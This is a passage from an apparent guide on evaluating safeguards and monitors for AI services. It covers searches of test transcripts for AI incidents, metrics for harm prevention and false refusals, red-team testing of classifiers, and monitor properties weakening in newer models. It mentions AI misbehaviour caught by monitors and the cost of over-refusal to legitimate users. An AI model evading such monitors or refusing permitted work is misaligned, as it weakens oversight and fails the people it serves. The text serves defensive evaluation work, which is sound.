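A search of past records can find problems that nobody had predicted, but only in the records it covers. Anthropic found three of the four incidents described above by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. One of these contained a fourth incident, which took place in January 2026 and which Anthropic discovered in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simple scan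 had flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, although Claude may share some blind spots with the models under review.

A review can't prevent harm that has already happened, but the developer can use the findings to improve the policy and to help any affected people it can still identify.

### What to measure

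A single score isn't enough to judge whether a policy is working, because a service can improve one measure by making another worse. For example, refusing every request would avert the most harm but also turn away every legitimate one.

| Measure | How to estimate it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | Rerun cases with and without the response and grade the results | Graders see the answer, not what the user does with it |
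| Precision | Rerun a random sample of flags with the response off | Labels for harmful requests count those the model would have refused anyway |
| False positives by group | Find the share of each group's harmless requests that the system flags | The service rarely knows a user's profession |
| Delay | Record the added waiting time, including the slowest cases | An average hides a few very long waits |
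| Tasks abandoned | Compare groups in a randomized trial | People also leave when they have finished |
| Successful appeals | Track how many appeals succeed and how long they take | Many harmless users never appeal |
| Users' trust | Compare surveys and return visits between randomized groups | People who have left don't answer surveys |

A gap in refusal rates between subjects or languages is hard to interpret, because it may reflect a real difference in risk and the developer doesn't see the outcomes of refused requests. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) addresses the same problem in New York City. It uses the nearly random assignment of defendants to judges to estimate each racial group's average risk of misconduct, including defendants whom judges had detained. About two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants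 was due to unequal treatment of people with the same risk. A developer can estimate risk more directly by rerunning a random sample of refused requests from each subject or language.

Appeals are an unreliable guide to the false positive rate. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so 60 successes in 100 appeals wouldn't mean that 60 percent of all flags were wrong. A fall in appeals could mean fewer mistakes, or that users have stopped expecting an answer. Developers have published flag rates and some error rates, but apparently no figures on abandoned tasks, successful appeals or trust that could be used to compare responses.

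### Why the detector's accuracy isn't enough

A detector can do well on its own test while the policy that uses it fails to prevent most harms. Suppose a probe catches 90 of 100 bad cases. In 72 of these (80 percent), the signal arrives before the harmful part of the answer reaches the user. The response works in 70 percent of those 72, or about 50 cases. If one in five of the people it stopped gets the same help by asking again, the policy prevents only about 40 of the 100 harms. Improving the probe to catch 95 cases would prevent about two more, while delivering every signal in time would instead prevent about ten more.

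The parts of a response policy can also interfere with each other. A more sensitive probe may flag so many cases that reviewers begin to miss real ones. A fallback model may continue from a false claim the first model made. A developer will notice such failures only by running the probe, the further check, the response, the notice to the user and the appeal together.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* judged Anthropic's classifier systems by what testers acting as attackers got out of the protected model, rather than by how accurately the classifiers sorted examples. An answer counted as harmful if its score on a list of grading criteria was at least half that of the answer from a model without safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure how much harm the classifiers prevent, but a full test would also check whether harmless users finished their work after a refusal.

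The developer should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the probe, the threshold, the fallback model or the tools an agent can use, and before it offers the service in a new language or to a new group of customers. It should also retest after a published attack or a serious incident. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening in new models, some faster than AISI had expected, so the developer shouldn't assume that a good result for one model will hold for the next.

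The tests also need repeating on a schedule, even if the developer has changed nothing. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more over one model's lifetime than from one model to the next, though updates to the service's instructions may explain part of the variation. A signal may also lose its value if training puts pressure on it.
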